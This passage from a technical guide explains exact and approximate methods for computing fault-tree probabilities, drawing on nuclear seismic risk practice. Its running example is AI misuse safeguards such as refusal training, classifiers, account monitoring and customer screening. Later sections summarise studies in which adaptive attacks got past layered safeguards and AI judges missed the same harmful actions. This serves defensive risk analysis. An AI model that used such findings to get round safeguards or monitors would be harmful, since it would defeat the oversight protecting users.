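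Listing paths works only for small diagrams. When Yue and colleagues tried it on models of electricity grids with more than 100 basic events, which were outages of lines and generators, the text files of paths grew to the order of terabytes. The rule for nodes avoids this because a program can calculate each node once, store the answer, and reuse it whenever another path reaches the same node.

With stored answers, the calculation took under a minute even for their largest case:

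| Outages in the model | Sum of cut sets | Min cut upper bound | Exact | Time for the BDD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.409 | 0.341 | 0.335 | 0.06 seconds |
| 150 | 0.514 | 0.407 | 0.389 | 0.7 seconds |
| 1,000 | 0.709 | 0.514 | 0.465 | 28 seconds |
| 1,000, with more single-outage failures | 1.046 | 0.655 | 0.610 | 29 seconds |
| 1,250 | 1.384 | 0.756 | 0.710 | 44 seconds |

The outage rates were sampled at random, and no cut set had more than three events, so the calculation may not be as fast on a full nuclear model. Still, these times show that size alone is a poor reason to accept a sum above 1.

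A programmer who copies such an algorithm should check whether it takes success or failure probabilities as input. Yue and colleagues' printed pseudocode assigns 1 to the end point where the top event does not occur and 0 to the one where it does. It works if the user enters success probabilities, and the running example then gives 0.272, the probability of no harm. Entering failure probabilities by mistake gives 0.563, which looks plausible but is wrong. Testing the code first on a small tree with a known answer will expose this kind of error.

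### Why the order of events matters

The five-node diagram asks first about refusal training and the classifier, the two safeguards that appear in more than one cut set. If the analyst starts with monitoring and screening instead, the diagram needs seven nodes. The answer is still 0.728, but the earlier questions settle less. After monitoring and screening, there are four different conditions for harm:

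- If both have failed, the attacker needs R or C to fail.
- If only monitoring has failed, the attacker needs R to fail.
- If only screening has failed, the attacker needs C to fail.
- If both have worked, the attacker needs R and C to fail.

The diagram must keep these four cases separate until later questions resolve them. By contrast, after the questions about refusal training and the classifier, at most one safeguard remains to be checked on any path.

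Two extra nodes don't matter, but the difference between orders can grow exponentially with the number of safeguards. In an example adapted from Bryant, an attacker has ten routes, each with two safeguards that no other route shares. If the analyst asks about both safeguards on one route before going on to the next, the diagram needs 22 nodes, including the end points. If the analyst asks about one safeguard on every route before asking about the other ten, the diagram needs 2,048 nodes, because by the halfway point it has to distinguish every possible set of routes on which the first safeguard has failed.

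Finding the best order is itself a hard computational problem, so programs use rules of thumb. One rule, which Yue and colleagues mention, is to start with the events that recur most, as in the five-node diagram. Another sensible rule is to keep related events together, as in the example of the ten routes.

For some formulas, no variable order keeps the BDD small. Bryant proved that BDDs for multiplying two whole numbers grow exponentially with the length of the numbers, whatever the order. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg proved that calculating the exact probability of a fault tree is NP-hard, which means that no known method, with or without BDDs, is fast for every tree.

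Many trees need far fewer nodes than the worst case. The system that fails when any three of six components fail needs only 12, because the diagram only has to track how many components have failed so far. Inclusion-exclusion needs more than a million terms for the same system.

### Keep shared events as symbols

If no event appears twice in a tree, the analyst doesn't need a BDD and can work upwards one gate at a time. Dang, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga (2024), in *Fuzzy Fault Trees Formalized*, illustrate this with a road trip that fails if the phone fails and the car also fails, through either its engine or its battery. With failure probabilities of 0.8 for the phone, 0.1 for the engine and 0.4 for the battery, the exact answer is

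0.8 × [1 − (1 − 0.1) × (1 − 0.4)] = 0.368

The same procedure gives the wrong answer for the running example, because refusal training and the classifier each appear on two routes. Treating the routes as independent at the OR gate gives 0.765, which is the min cut upper bound.

Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg's method corrects this by leaving the shared failure probabilities as symbols until the end. Let r stand for the failure probability of refusal training and c for that of the classifier. The three routes then have probabilities of rc, 0.6r and 0.3c, and the OR gate gives

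1 − (1 − rc) × (1 − 0.6r) × (1 − 0.3c)

When the analyst multiplies this out, some terms contain r² or c². The probability that refusal training fails and refusal training fails is just the probability that it fails, so r² becomes r and c² becomes c. The expression then simplifies to

0.6r + 0.3c + 0.1rc

With r = 0.95 and c = 0.40, this is 0.57 + 0.12 + 0.038 = 0.728. The calculation that gave 0.765 differs only in how it treats the squares. The analyst can also use this short formula to try other values.

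For trees with a limited number of shared parts, this method's running time grows in proportion to the size of the tree. In Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg's experiments, it was competitive overall with Storm-dft, a leading program that uses BDDs, and considerably faster when few parts were shared.

### Simulate campaigns

Monte Carlo simulation estimates the probability as the fraction of many simulated campaigns that end in harm. For each campaign, a program draws a random number between 0 and 1 for every safeguard and treats the safeguard as failed if the number is no greater than its failure probability. Suppose the draws are 0.41 for refusal training, 0.73 for the classifier, 0.22 for monitoring and 0.88 for screening. Refusal training and monitoring fail, because their draws are below their failure probabilities of 0.95 and 0.60, and the other two work. The attacker can spread the request over several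 sessions, so the program counts this campaign as harmful.

The estimate is the harmful share of all simulated campaigns. If the true probability is p and the program runs N campaigns, the standard error is

√(p × (1 − p) / N)

In the running example, simulating 10,000 campaigns gives a standard error of 0.0045, so about 95% of such simulations will produce an answer between 0.719 and 0.737. This is precise enough to reject both 1.07 and 0.765.

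Yoo and Heo use a related formula for the percentage error, which is twice the standard error as a share of p:

percentage error = 200 × √((1 − p) / (N × p))

The formula shows why nuclear analysts seldom rely on plain simulation. To estimate a probability of 4 in 10 million to within 10%, a program has to simulate a billion cases, because nearly all of them end safely and reveal little. For unreliable safeguards the position is reversed. The table scales the failure probabilities of the running example down, as before, and compares the excess in the sum with the number of campaigns needed for an error of 10%:

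| Failure probabilities | Exact probability | Excess in the sum | Campaigns to simulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the running example | 0.728 | 47% | 150 |
| Divided by 2 | 0.225 | 19% | 1,400 |
| Divided by 10 | 0.01036 | 3.3% | 38,000 |
| Divided by 100 | 0.0001067 | 0.3% | 3.7 million |

Simulation takes the least computation where adding cut set probabilities is least accurate. Yoo and Heo also recommend simulation as an independent check, because it can use the tree's gates directly, without a list of cut sets.

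A program can use importance sampling when the top event is rare, so a model of weak safeguards rarely needs it. The technique makes failures artificially common, then gives each result a smaller weight to compensate. Yoo and Heo drew random numbers only between 0 and 0.1 for two events under an AND gate and multiplied the result by 0.01, which cut the error to about a tenth. For OR gates, the right factor changed with the failure probabilities, and they derived it from the top-event probability, which is what an analyst is trying to find.

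Simulation error matters more when the analyst compares two designs. Withdrawing the customised models in the running example lowers the probability of harm from 0.728 to 0.722. If the analyst runs 10,000 campaigns for each design with fresh random numbers, the standard error of the difference is 0.0063, which is larger than the true difference of 0.006. The estimated probability of harm could easily rise when the route is removed. Using the same random numbers for both designs cuts the standard error to 0.0008, because the two runs then differ only in campaigns where the customised model is the sole open route.

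### When timing changes the answer

Simulation is the best choice when the order of events within a campaign affects the outcome. The fault tree treats monitoring as successful if it detects the attacker at any point in the 50 attempts. But an alert at attempt 40 is too late if the attacker got what they wanted at attempt 10.

Suppose each attempt has a 5.8% chance of breaking refusal training and a 1% chance of raising an alert that closes the account. Suppose also that the classifier gives no protection and that the attacker needs only one break. The attacker then succeeds if the break comes before any alert, which happens in about 83% of campaigns. The tree's method for the route spread over sessions, which multiplies the chance of a break during the campaign by the chance of no alert throughout it, gives only 57%. That route may need several sessions after the break, so the right figure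 depends on how long the attacker has to stay undetected.

An analyst could derive the 83% with algebra, but a simulation needs only a loop over the attempts and is easy to extend. For instance, the analyst can let the attacker open a new account after a ban, or let the developer repair a jailbreak after a week. Without a simulation, each addition would require a new derivation or a much larger fault tree.

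### Choose a method

For up to about 20 basic events, listing every combination is usually the best choice. The calculation fits in a spreadsheet for five or six safeguards and in a few lines of code for 20, and a reviewer can check it without specialist knowledge. The method also handles successes and NOT gates without special rules.

A BDD is better for larger trees. Forty events have about a trillion combinations, but their diagram may need only a few hundred nodes if the events are ordered well. A BDD also saves work when the analyst has to repeat the calculation, for example to work out importance measures, because the diagram stays the same and only the numbers at its nodes change. *Application of Binary Decision Diagram Approach for Fault Tree Quantification* (Boufenar and Merrouche, 2025), which applies the method to earthquake risk at a research reactor, recommends it for models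 with many likely failures.

Simulation suits models in which timing matters or failures depend on one another in complicated ways. Analysts can also combine it with cut sets when a model is too large for either method alone. *A Hybrid Approach for a Multi-unit Probabilistic Risk Model* (Soga, Higo and Miura, 2024) does this for sites with several reactors.

An analyst who already has a Bayesian network, such as the one Murray and colleagues use for AI-assisted cybercrime, doesn't need separate fault tree software. *A Unified Compositional View of Attack Tree Metrics* (2025) points out that Bayesian networks generalise fault trees. The analyst can enter the running example as a network with four independent inputs, and an exact solver will return 0.728.

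Yue and colleagues (2020) compared three open-source BDD packages, Sylvan, CUDD and Tulip-dd, and found that none had a built-in function for calculating probabilities. They judged Tulip-dd the easiest to install and wrote the missing function in Python. In *An Open Source, Parallel, and Distributed Web-Based Probabilistic Risk Assessment Platform*, Diaconeasa, Gupta and colleagues (2024) describe a project to build a complete open tool for nuclear analysts. They say the analysts' existing programs have not kept up with advances in technology.

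### What "exact" means

The result of 0.728 is exact for the model as drawn, which assumes that the failure probabilities are right, the four failures are independent, and the attacker has no other routes. If the analyst has overlooked a fourth independent route that is open in 20% of campaigns, the true probability of harm is 0.782. All the methods will still give 0.728 because they start from the same tree.

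Errors in the inputs will often be larger than errors from the method. If q is the failure probability of refusal training, the top node of the BDD gives

P(top event) = 0.76q + 0.12 × (1 − q) = 0.12 + 0.64q

An error of 0.1 in q therefore changes the answer by 0.064. Simulating 10,000 campaigns gives a standard error equivalent to an error of only 0.007 in q, and no test of refusal training is likely to be that precise. Once the analyst stops summing the cut sets' probabilities, better measurements will usually improve the estimate more than a better algorithm would.

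The analyst can carry a range through the calculation, but adding the ranges of the two terms makes the result too wide. Suppose q lies between 0.58 and 1. The first term, 0.76q, then lies between 0.44 and 0.76, and the second, 0.12 × (1 − q), lies between 0 and 0.05. Adding the lower ends and the upper ends gives a range from 0.44 to 0.81. The correct range is 0.49 to 0.76, because q has the same value in both terms.

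Dang and colleagues give a counterexample showing why BDD methods can't simply be extended to "fuzzy" probabilities, which attach a degree of plausibility to each value in a range. *Fuzzy Fault Trees* (2025) provides algorithms for fuzzy probabilities, including one for trees with shared events. Plain ranges in a coherent tree are easier to handle, because the analyst only has to calculate the overall probability twice, once with every failure probability at its lowest value and once with every one at its highest.

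These extremes can be too pessimistic if several inputs are uncertain, because the inputs are unlikely to all be at their worst together. A typical spread is then more informative, and the analyst can estimate it by drawing the inputs at random, as Murray and colleagues do. *Variance Computation for Weighted Model Counting with Knowledge Compilation Approach* (2026) instead gives an algorithm that calculates the variance of the answer exactly. The algorithm is efficient for a class of diagrams that includes BDDs with a fixed order of events, but the paper proves that the problem is intractable for BDDs whose paths may use different orders.

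## Combine exact and approximate methods in large models

A full model of a nuclear plant has thousands of basic events, which is too many for a complete BDD. Simulation can estimate the total, but it doesn't produce the list of cut sets that analysts use to find weak points. Adding cut set probabilities is too inaccurate for earthquakes, which can make many failures likely at once. Analysts have therefore developed hybrid methods that solve part of a model exactly and approximate the rest.

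### Why earthquakes forced the issue

Analysts divide earthquakes into bands by peak ground acceleration, the strongest shaking at the site, measured as a multiple of gravity (g). For each band, they estimate how often such earthquakes occur and how likely they are to break each component. Bäckström and colleagues explain that stronger earthquakes are less frequent but break more components, and that failure probabilities approach 1 in the highest bands. The same likely failures also appear in many cut sets, so the cut sets overlap heavily.

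Early seismic studies avoided the problem by using mutually exclusive cut sets for earthquake damage and treating random faults only roughly, according to *A Simple Approach to Calculate CDF with Non-rare Events* (Lim, 2021). When regulators began to rely more on risk results, analysts had to model random faults in detail. At first they solved a small tree of earthquake damage exactly and passed its results to the existing plant model. More recently they have merged the tree and the plant model, so programs designed for rare failures now have to process the earthquake damage as well.

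In Lim's figures for a Korean plant, the conventional estimates for earthquakes of 0.1 to 0.2 g add up to a core-damage frequency 3.3 times as high as the corrected one. For earthquakes of 0.3 to 0.4 g, their total is 44% too high.

### Solve the most probable cut sets exactly

The best-known hybrid is ACUBE, a program that the US-based Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) distributes. EPRI's *Seismic Risk Quantification (Task 13)* recommends ACUBE or other BDD software for seismic models because their many likely failures cause overcounting. Jung (2014), in *Method to Calculate Accurate Top Event Probability in a Seismic PSA*, describes how it works:

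1. Divide the cut sets into a major group, which has the higher probabilities, and a minor group.
2. Convert the major group into a BDD and calculate its exact probability, Q_BDD.
3. Apply the min cut upper bound to the minor group to get Q_MCUB.
4. Combine the two as 1 − (1 − Q_BDD) × (1 − Q_MCUB).

RiskSpectrum, a commercial PRA program, uses the same formula in another form:

P(top event) ≈ Q_BDD + (1 − Q_BDD) × Q_MCUB

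In the running example, the two most probable cut sets are {R, M} and {R, C}. Their exact combined probability is 0.722. The remaining cut set, {S, C}, has probability 0.12, so the hybrid result is 0.722 + 0.278 × 0.12 = 0.755. This is only slightly closer to the exact answer of 0.728 than the min cut upper bound of 0.765 is. The formula still doesn't account for the classifier that the customised model and the single-session route share.

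Hybrids usually do better on long lists. Jung reports that most of the overestimate in practical models comes from the most probable cut sets, which have the largest overlaps. Bäckström, Krcal and Wang (2016), in *MCS BDD*, varied the split on four real lists. One of them had 9,899 cut sets, many of them likely once the initiating event had occurred:

| Cut sets in the BDD | Excess over the last row | Nodes | Time to build the BDD |
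|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | – | – |
| 189 | 1.0% | 186 | 0.009 seconds |
| 726 | 0.1% | 865 | 0.009 seconds |
| 2,241 | 0.01% | 3,401 | 0.04 seconds |
| 9,899 | – | 1,965,378 | 110 seconds |

Converting 2% of the list removed nearly all the excess. The last row also used stricter settings inside the BDD, which explains some of the extra nodes.

Those settings control a second approximation. At an exact node, the program works out which other events must still occur to complete each remaining cut set once an event has failed. At an approximate node, it follows only the cut sets that contain the event, then combines them with the others as if the two groups were independent. In the running example, an approximate node for refusal training gives 0.755 again. The program therefore reserves exact nodes for events that are likely and important. In another of the four lists, raising the number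 of events with exact nodes from 11 to 218 lengthened the calculation from 0.1 to 89 seconds and lowered the result by less than 0.1%.

Jung notes that, for a coherent tree, the ACUBE result is at least the exact value and at most the min cut upper bound. This guarantee doesn't cover cut sets that include successes, which can overlap heavily even when failures are rare. In one of Jung's examples, harm occurs if A fails while B works, or if A fails while C works. Each component fails with a probability of 0.01. The sum of the two cut set probabilities is 0.0198, almost twice the exact 0.0100, because B and C usually both work.

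### Events that exclude each other

The combining formula subtracts an overlap between the two groups of cut sets. This subtraction can be wrong if the groups contain mutually exclusive events, such as maintenance on two backup pumps that a plant never services at the same time. RiskSpectrum therefore used to add Q_BDD and Q_MCUB in such cases. Adding them is cautious, but Bäckström and colleagues warn that it can give a worse estimate than applying the min cut upper bound to the whole list of cut sets.

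An invented example shows the difficulty. Suppose half of all attackers have a personal account and half have a business account, and nobody has both. The chance that at least one cut set in each group occurs depends on the account:

| Account | Major group (exact) | Minor group (approximate) | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.72 |
| Business | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.82 |
| Average | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.77 |

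If the two groups are independent once the account type is known, 0.77 is exact. Adding the averages gives 0.90, which is much too high. Applying the ordinary formula to the averages gives 0.76, which is slightly too low and so no longer an upper bound.

The 2026 revision of RiskSpectrum combines the groups separately for each exclusive event, as in the last column. It gathers the minor cut sets that contain a given exclusive event into one combined event, then inserts the combined event at the right place in the BDD. The program still applies the min cut upper bound separately to a third group of cut sets, which it keeps insignificant. Bäckström and colleagues justify the revision with algebra but don't report how much it changes the results for a plant.

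### Convert the important part of each branch

Methods that start from a finished list of cut sets can't correct mistakes in the list. *Comparison of Various Quantification Approaches for Seismic PSA* (Han, 2023) demonstrates this with a large training model at 1.225 g. Han generated the cut sets with the delete-term approximation, which leaves out success probabilities, and converted up to 3,000 of them into a BDD, but the result for one sequence was still 15 times too high.

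With the same limit on conversion, Park and Jung's subtraction method gave one sequence a probability of −0.0007 instead of 0.0014. A negative probability is obviously wrong, but a reviewer could easily miss the error in another sequence, whose probability was 43% too low.

Han got much better results by changing the model before generating the cut sets. Seismic models usually begin with a small event tree for the main earthquake damage, followed by larger trees for the safety systems. After Han rewrote the small tree in BDD form, both methods came within about 1% of the simulation for the sequence whose earlier result had been negative.

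In Lim's similar method, the analyst adds successes to the fault tree by hand so that combinations of earthquake failures become mutually exclusive, but leaves the rare random faults unchanged. This is practical because Korean plant models include at most a few dozen earthquake failures. Reviewers can also read the resulting cut sets directly, which is difficult after a program has converted them into a BDD.

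In the two sequences that lead to later event trees, Lim's conventional estimates were 3.6 to 4.0 times the corrected ones. A program that converted cut sets afterwards gave estimates within 11% of those from Lim's method, although it converted only about 10% to 21% of the cut sets in each sequence.

The later trees contain likely failures too, but their branches are too large to convert completely. Han (2024), in *A hybrid approach of partially applying BDD for seismic PSA quantification*, therefore separates each branch into an important part, F, and the rest, Y. For F, Han suggests taking the cut sets that make up 95% to 99% of the branch's probability, or those with a probability of at least 0.1. The branch then has three mutually exclusive outcomes:

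- F occurs, so the branch fails.
- F does not occur but Y does, so the branch fails.
- Neither occurs, so the branch works.

The program represents F and its absence exactly and uses ordinary methods for Y. Suppose customer screening fails if an attacker deceives it, with probability 0.30, or if there is an outage, with probability 0.001. The exact probability that screening works is 0.70 × 0.999 = 0.6993. Partial conversion leaves out only the 0.999, which gives 0.70, while the delete-term approximation leaves out both factors, which gives 1.

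Analysts can use their existing software for the rest of the calculation. Han advises them to add up the probabilities of the resulting cut sets rather than use the min cut upper bound, because the many successes can make that bound too low.

### A sound total with bad sequences

Han tested partial conversion on a seismic model with 3,165 basic events and 3,807 gates. A simulation with a billion samples provided the reference values. Both methods in the comparison solved the first event tree with a BDD, but one treated the later branches conventionally and the other converted them partially. For very strong shaking of 1.2247 g, the probabilities of core damage were:

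| Part of the model | Simulation | Conventional later branches | Partial BDD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three sequences from the first tree | 0.953 | 0.953 | 0.953 |
| Loss of off-site power, sequence 5 | 0.00388 | 0.0104 | 0.00392 |
| Loss of off-site power, sequence 6 | 0.00106 | 0.00201 | 0.00107 |
| Loss of off-site power, sequence 7 | 0.00346 | 0.00521 | 0.00350 |
| Ten other later sequences | 0.0033 | 0.0041 | 0.0034 |
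| Total | 0.964 | 0.974 | 0.964 |

The conventional total was only 1% too high, although its estimate for sequence 5 was 2.7 times too high. The three sequences from the first tree make up about 99% of the total, and both methods solve them exactly. The 13 later sequences make up about 1.2%, so overestimating their sum by 85% raised the total by about 1% (0.012 × 0.85).

The most extreme ratio in Han's results is less informative because the simulation's sampling error for that sequence was 61%. The conventional method's estimate for this rare sequence appeared to be 4.8 times too high. The largest deviation for partial conversion, 3.4%, comes from the same sequence. Among later sequences with a sampling error below 1%, the conventional method's estimates were up to 2.7 times too high, while partial conversion was within 2.1%.

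At half the acceleration, component failure probabilities were about 0.04 or less, and the conventional method's results were at most 12% too high in the well-estimated sequences. The case for partial conversion is therefore much weaker at that acceleration.

Errors could go unnoticed in the same way in a risk model of AI safeguards. If one product gives harmful help in almost every campaign, the total probability will be close to 1 whatever the analyst calculates for the other products. Errors in those calculations could still lead the developer to improve the wrong safeguard on the other products.

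At the Leibstadt plant, Zvoncek and Nusbaumer replaced the min cut upper bound with RiskSpectrum's hybrid method and accounted for success probabilities. This lowered the total core-damage frequency by 33.5%, from 1.55 to 1.03 per million years. The estimate for earthquakes fell by 43%, which had a large effect because they had made up 63% of the original total. Their share fell to 52%, while that of transients rose from 8% to 11%.

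Likely failures also mattered outside the earthquake model. For periods when the plant was at low power or shut down, the estimated frequency of fuel damage from internal fires fell by 66%, compared with 49% for earthquakes. Zvoncek and Nusbaumer traced most of the reduction for fires to human errors and to the time an important safety system spends in planned maintenance. AI safeguards that depend on human reviewers, or that developers sometimes switch off for updates, could similarly introduce likely failures.

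### When an AI model needs a hybrid

Most models of AI safeguards are small enough to solve exactly. A hybrid of exact and approximate methods becomes useful only when one model has to cover many products, attackers and routes that the analyst can't separate. Products that share no safeguards or attackers can have separate trees. Different types of attacker can also have separate trees, and the analyst can then average the results, weighted by how common each type is.

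Shared safeguards make separation harder, but it is sometimes still possible. Suppose a developer sells ten products, each with its own refusal training, and one attacker tries them all. The products share a classifier and account monitoring, and customer screening protects a customised version of one product. Each safeguard has the same failure probability as in the running example, and failures are independent. There are 21 cut sets: ten single-session routes, ten spread-out routes and one route through the customised version.

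The cut set probabilities add up to 9.62, and the min cut upper bound is 1.000 to three decimal places. To find the exact answer, the analyst can consider the shared safeguards first. At least one product's refusals will almost certainly fail, so the attacker succeeds if the classifier fails (probability 0.40). If the classifier works, the attacker needs monitoring to fail, which adds 0.60 × 0.60 = 0.36. The exact probability is 0.76.

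This model has only 13 basic events, so solving it doesn't require a hybrid method. A model with hundreds of events and many shared safeguards might require one, and the analyst would then have no exact answer to compare with the result.

### Check a hybrid by moving the split

The analyst can test a hybrid by putting more cut sets into the BDD and watching the result. For the ten products, adding the cut sets in order of probability gives:

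| Cut sets in the BDD | Q_BDD | Hybrid result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.000 |
| 10 | 0.600 | 0.997 |
| 15 | 0.760 | 0.981 |
| 20 | 0.760 | 0.789 |
| 21 | 0.760 | 0.760 |

The result barely changes over the first ten cut sets, so an analyst who stopped there might think it had settled near 1. But at that point the ten single-session routes are still in the approximate group, where the formula treats them as independent even though they all require the same classifier to fail.

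The gap between the last two columns is a better test. In a coherent tree with independent events, the exact answer lies between Q_BDD, which covers only some of the cut sets, and the hybrid result. With ten cut sets in the BDD, the exact answer could be anywhere from 0.600 to 0.997. With 20, the range narrows to 0.760 to 0.789. Q_BDD is a reliable lower limit only if the BDD has no approximate nodes, since these can raise its value.

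Zvoncek and Nusbaumer moved the split between the exact and approximate parts for the whole Leibstadt model. The core-damage frequency was still falling when the program ran out of memory, with 97.5% of the cut-set list in the BDD, so they recommend making the approximate part as small as possible. They also found a plateau caused by the settings for individual events rather than by convergence. An analyst should therefore keep those settings fixed while moving the split, then tighten them separately.

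The reviewer should ask which split the program actually used. If RiskSpectrum reaches its node limit, it automatically moves more cut sets into the approximate group. For earthquakes at Leibstadt, Zvoncek and Nusbaumer had to leave 7.3% in that group because of memory limits, instead of the 5% they used elsewhere. The corrected earthquake estimate may therefore still be too high.

The analyst should repeat the test for every sequence or product that could affect a decision, because the total can stay stable while individual results change a lot. Moving the split also can't show whether the program left out cut sets or success probabilities when it made the list. A simulation of the original tree can detect both errors if it includes enough samples for the sequence being checked.

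## Allow for safeguards that fail together

The exact result of 0.728 still depends on the assumption that the four safeguards fail independently. The BDD and the simulation both rely on that assumption, so their agreement doesn't show that it is true.

Reliability engineers use the term common-cause failure when one cause makes several components fail. Rausand and Lundteigen warn in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* that such failures can undo the benefit of redundancy. Dung and Mai (2025) give an extreme case in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*. If ten safety techniques each fail with a probability of 0.1 and are independent, the probability that all ten fail is one in ten billion. If they always fail together, that probability is 0.1, the same as with a single technique.

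### Why AI safeguards may share weaknesses

Developers often make a content classifier by retraining a general language model. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) lists four public classifiers, all built from Llama, Mistral or Gemma models. If a company protects a Llama model with a Llama-based classifier, the two may misread the same requests.

Safeguards can also share training data. If a developer trains the refusals and the classifier on the same examples, a kind of request missing from those examples may get past both. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that alignment varies by language, so two safeguards trained mostly on English may be weak in the same other languages.

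Buying safeguards from different companies may not do much to prevent them from failing together. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies. The 60% doesn't belong in a fault tree, because it measures how often wrong answers match, not how often both models are wrong.

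### What tests of joint failure have found

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, directly measured how often checks on an AI agent's proposed actions fail together. The test included 560 actions that the checks should have blocked. One check was a set of 174 text-matching rules, and the others were language models acting as judges.

| Pair of checks | Separate miss rates | Joint misses if independent | Joint misses measured |
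|---|---|---|---|
| Two AI judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Rules and one AI judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

When one of the two judges missed an action, the other also missed it about half the time. Misses overlapped about as much between judges from different vendors as between judges from the same vendor. The rules seemed to fail independently of the judges, although Yang's data had too few joint misses to establish this.

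A check that fails separately from the others can still be weak. The rules missed 53% of harmful actions in a set of cases they were not designed for. Adding more rules cut the rules' overall miss rate by a fifth, but the new rules caught nothing that any group of three judges had missed. The test did not include attackers who adapted to the checks, and such attackers might find more joint failures.

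Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, did use an adaptive attack. They put seven safeguards around an older open-weight model and tried to obtain answers to 100 harmful requests. The strongest safeguard was a classifier. The other six, tested separately, each let through 65% to 75% of requests. Multiplying those six rates gives 14%, but an attack on all six together succeeded 57% of the time.

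Much of this gap comes from counting the model's own refusals six times, since every test included them. The model alone failed on 74% of requests, and five of the six safeguards barely changed that. Alotaibi and Ahmed also counted the requests on which all six safeguards had failed in their separate tests, and got 47%, which is closer but still too low. An attack on the complete system is therefore better evidence than any combination of separate tests.

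The safeguards also failed together because some requests get past safeguards more easily than others. Differences in difficulty accounted for 71% of the association between safeguards on this model, but only 34% on a second one. An analyst can remove some of the dependence by drawing separate trees for easy and hard categories of request.

Safeguards that work in different ways may share fewer failures. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's safeguards on about 7,000 exchanges from jailbreak attempts, comparing separate classifiers with a probe, which reads the internal activity of the model it protects. The probe's scores correlated less with a classifier's than two classifiers' scores did with each other, and combining the probe with a classifier gave the best protection. But one of Alotaibi and Ahmed's probes, which caught 89% of plain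 harmful requests, caught none of the prompts that their attack had optimised.

### Limits on the joint probability

Without a joint test, the analyst can still set limits. If two safeguards fail with probabilities a and b, then

max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ P(both fail) ≤ min(a, b)

The two safeguards can't both fail more often than the more reliable one fails, which gives the upper limit. The lower limit follows because the two failures must overlap if their probabilities add up to more than 1.

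| Failure probabilities | Lowest | If independent | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 and 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.855 | 0.90 |
| 0.95 and 0.40 (refusals, classifier) | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| 0.40 and 0.60 (classifier, monitoring) | 0 | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| 0.001 and 0.001 | 0 | 0.000001 | 0.001 |

Dependence between safeguards can multiply the joint probability of two rare failures by a thousand, but it can hardly change that probability when both failures are nearly certain. It may still matter for the little protection that remains. Two safeguards with failure probabilities of 0.95 and 0.90 together block 14.5% of campaigns if their failures are independent and 10% in the worst case.

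The limits also show why an analyst shouldn't copy a correlation from one pair of safeguards to another. Alotaibi and Ahmed give the exact relation, in which ρ is the correlation between the two failures:

P(both fail) = ab + ρ × √(a(1 − a) × b(1 − b))

The median correlation between two judges was 0.43 under Yang's stricter way of counting misses. Using that value for refusal training and the classifier gives a joint probability of 0.426, above the limit of 0.40, because the highest correlation this pair can have is about 0.19.

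In the full running example, the probability of the top event could be anywhere from 0.55 to 1, depending on how the failures are related. The minimum is 0.55 because refusal training and monitoring must fail together at least that often (0.95 + 0.60 − 1). If all four failure probabilities were a hundred times smaller, the range would be 0 to 0.01, and its upper end would be about 94 times the probability for independent failures.

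### Put a shared cause into the tree

PTC's *Common Cause Analysis* describes the standard way to model dependence. The analyst replaces each affected basic event with an OR gate whose inputs are the safeguard's separate failure and the shared cause. The shared cause is a single basic event under several gates. The basic events are then independent again, so a BDD gives the exact answer.

The analyst has to lower the separate failure probabilities so that each safeguard still fails as often as it did in tests. If x is the probability of the shared cause and q is the safeguard's total failure probability, the separate failure probability is

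q′ = (q − x) / (1 − x)

Suppose a shared cause with a probability of 0.30 defeats both refusal training and the classifier. Their separate failure probabilities become 0.929 and 0.143. The calculation then has two cases:

- **The shared cause occurs (0.30).** Refusal training and the classifier both fail, so the attacker succeeds.
- **It does not occur (0.70).** The attacker succeeds with a probability of 0.613, which comes from the original tree with the two lower values.

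The top event is 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.613 = 0.729, compared with 0.728 for independent failures.

Subtracting x from q is another shortcut that works only for rare failures. For refusal training, it would give a separate failure probability of 0.65, and the OR gate would then give a total of 0.755 instead of 0.95.

If testers have run two safeguards on the same cases, the analyst can estimate the shared cause from the results:

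x = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b) / P(neither fails)

In Yang's test, both judges caught the action in 84.1% of cases, which gives a probability of about 0.05 for a shared cause of failure. This cause accounts for more than 90% of their joint misses. Treating it as a single cause is a convenient simplification, since the joint misses may come from a mixture of blind spots and difficult cases.

A reviewer should ask whether the original tests included the shared cause. If the tests missed it, the analyst should add it without lowering the other probabilities. The probability of the top event in the example would then rise to 0.810.

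### When shared failure raises or lowers risk

The same shared cause has different effects depending on which two safeguards it defeats. In every row below, each safeguard keeps its own total failure probability:

| Safeguards that share the cause | Both fail, if independent | Both fail, with shared cause | Top event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training and classifier | 0.380 | 0.393 | 0.729 |
| Refusal training and monitoring | 0.570 | 0.579 | 0.733 |
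| Screening and classifier | 0.120 | 0.300 | 0.737 |
| Classifier and monitoring | 0.240 | 0.343 | 0.630 |
| Refusal training and screening | 0.285 | 0.300 | 0.722 |
| Monitoring and screening | 0.180 | 0.300 | 0.728 |

Shared failure raises risk where safeguards back each other up and lowers it where they guard alternative routes. The classifier and monitoring guard alternative routes, because once refusal training has failed, the attacker needs only one of them to fail. At least one fails in 76% of campaigns if they fail independently, but in only 66% with the shared cause, because their failures coincide more often.

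A shared cause of failure raises the risk on the single-session route, where refusal training and the classifier must both fail, but lowers the combined risk from the other routes, which they guard separately. The two effects nearly cancel. If monitoring failed with a probability of 0.80 instead of 0.60, the shared cause would slightly lower the total risk, so the analyst should calculate the whole tree before deciding which effect is larger.

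The balance is very different when failures are rare. If every probability, including that of the shared cause, is a hundred times smaller, a cause that defeats refusal training and the classifier raises the probability of the top event about 29-fold, from 0.000107 to 0.00305. The rise is large because one event with a probability of 0.003 is enough for an attacker who would otherwise need two rare failures. A cause that defeats the classifier and monitoring lowers the probability of the top event by only about 27%.

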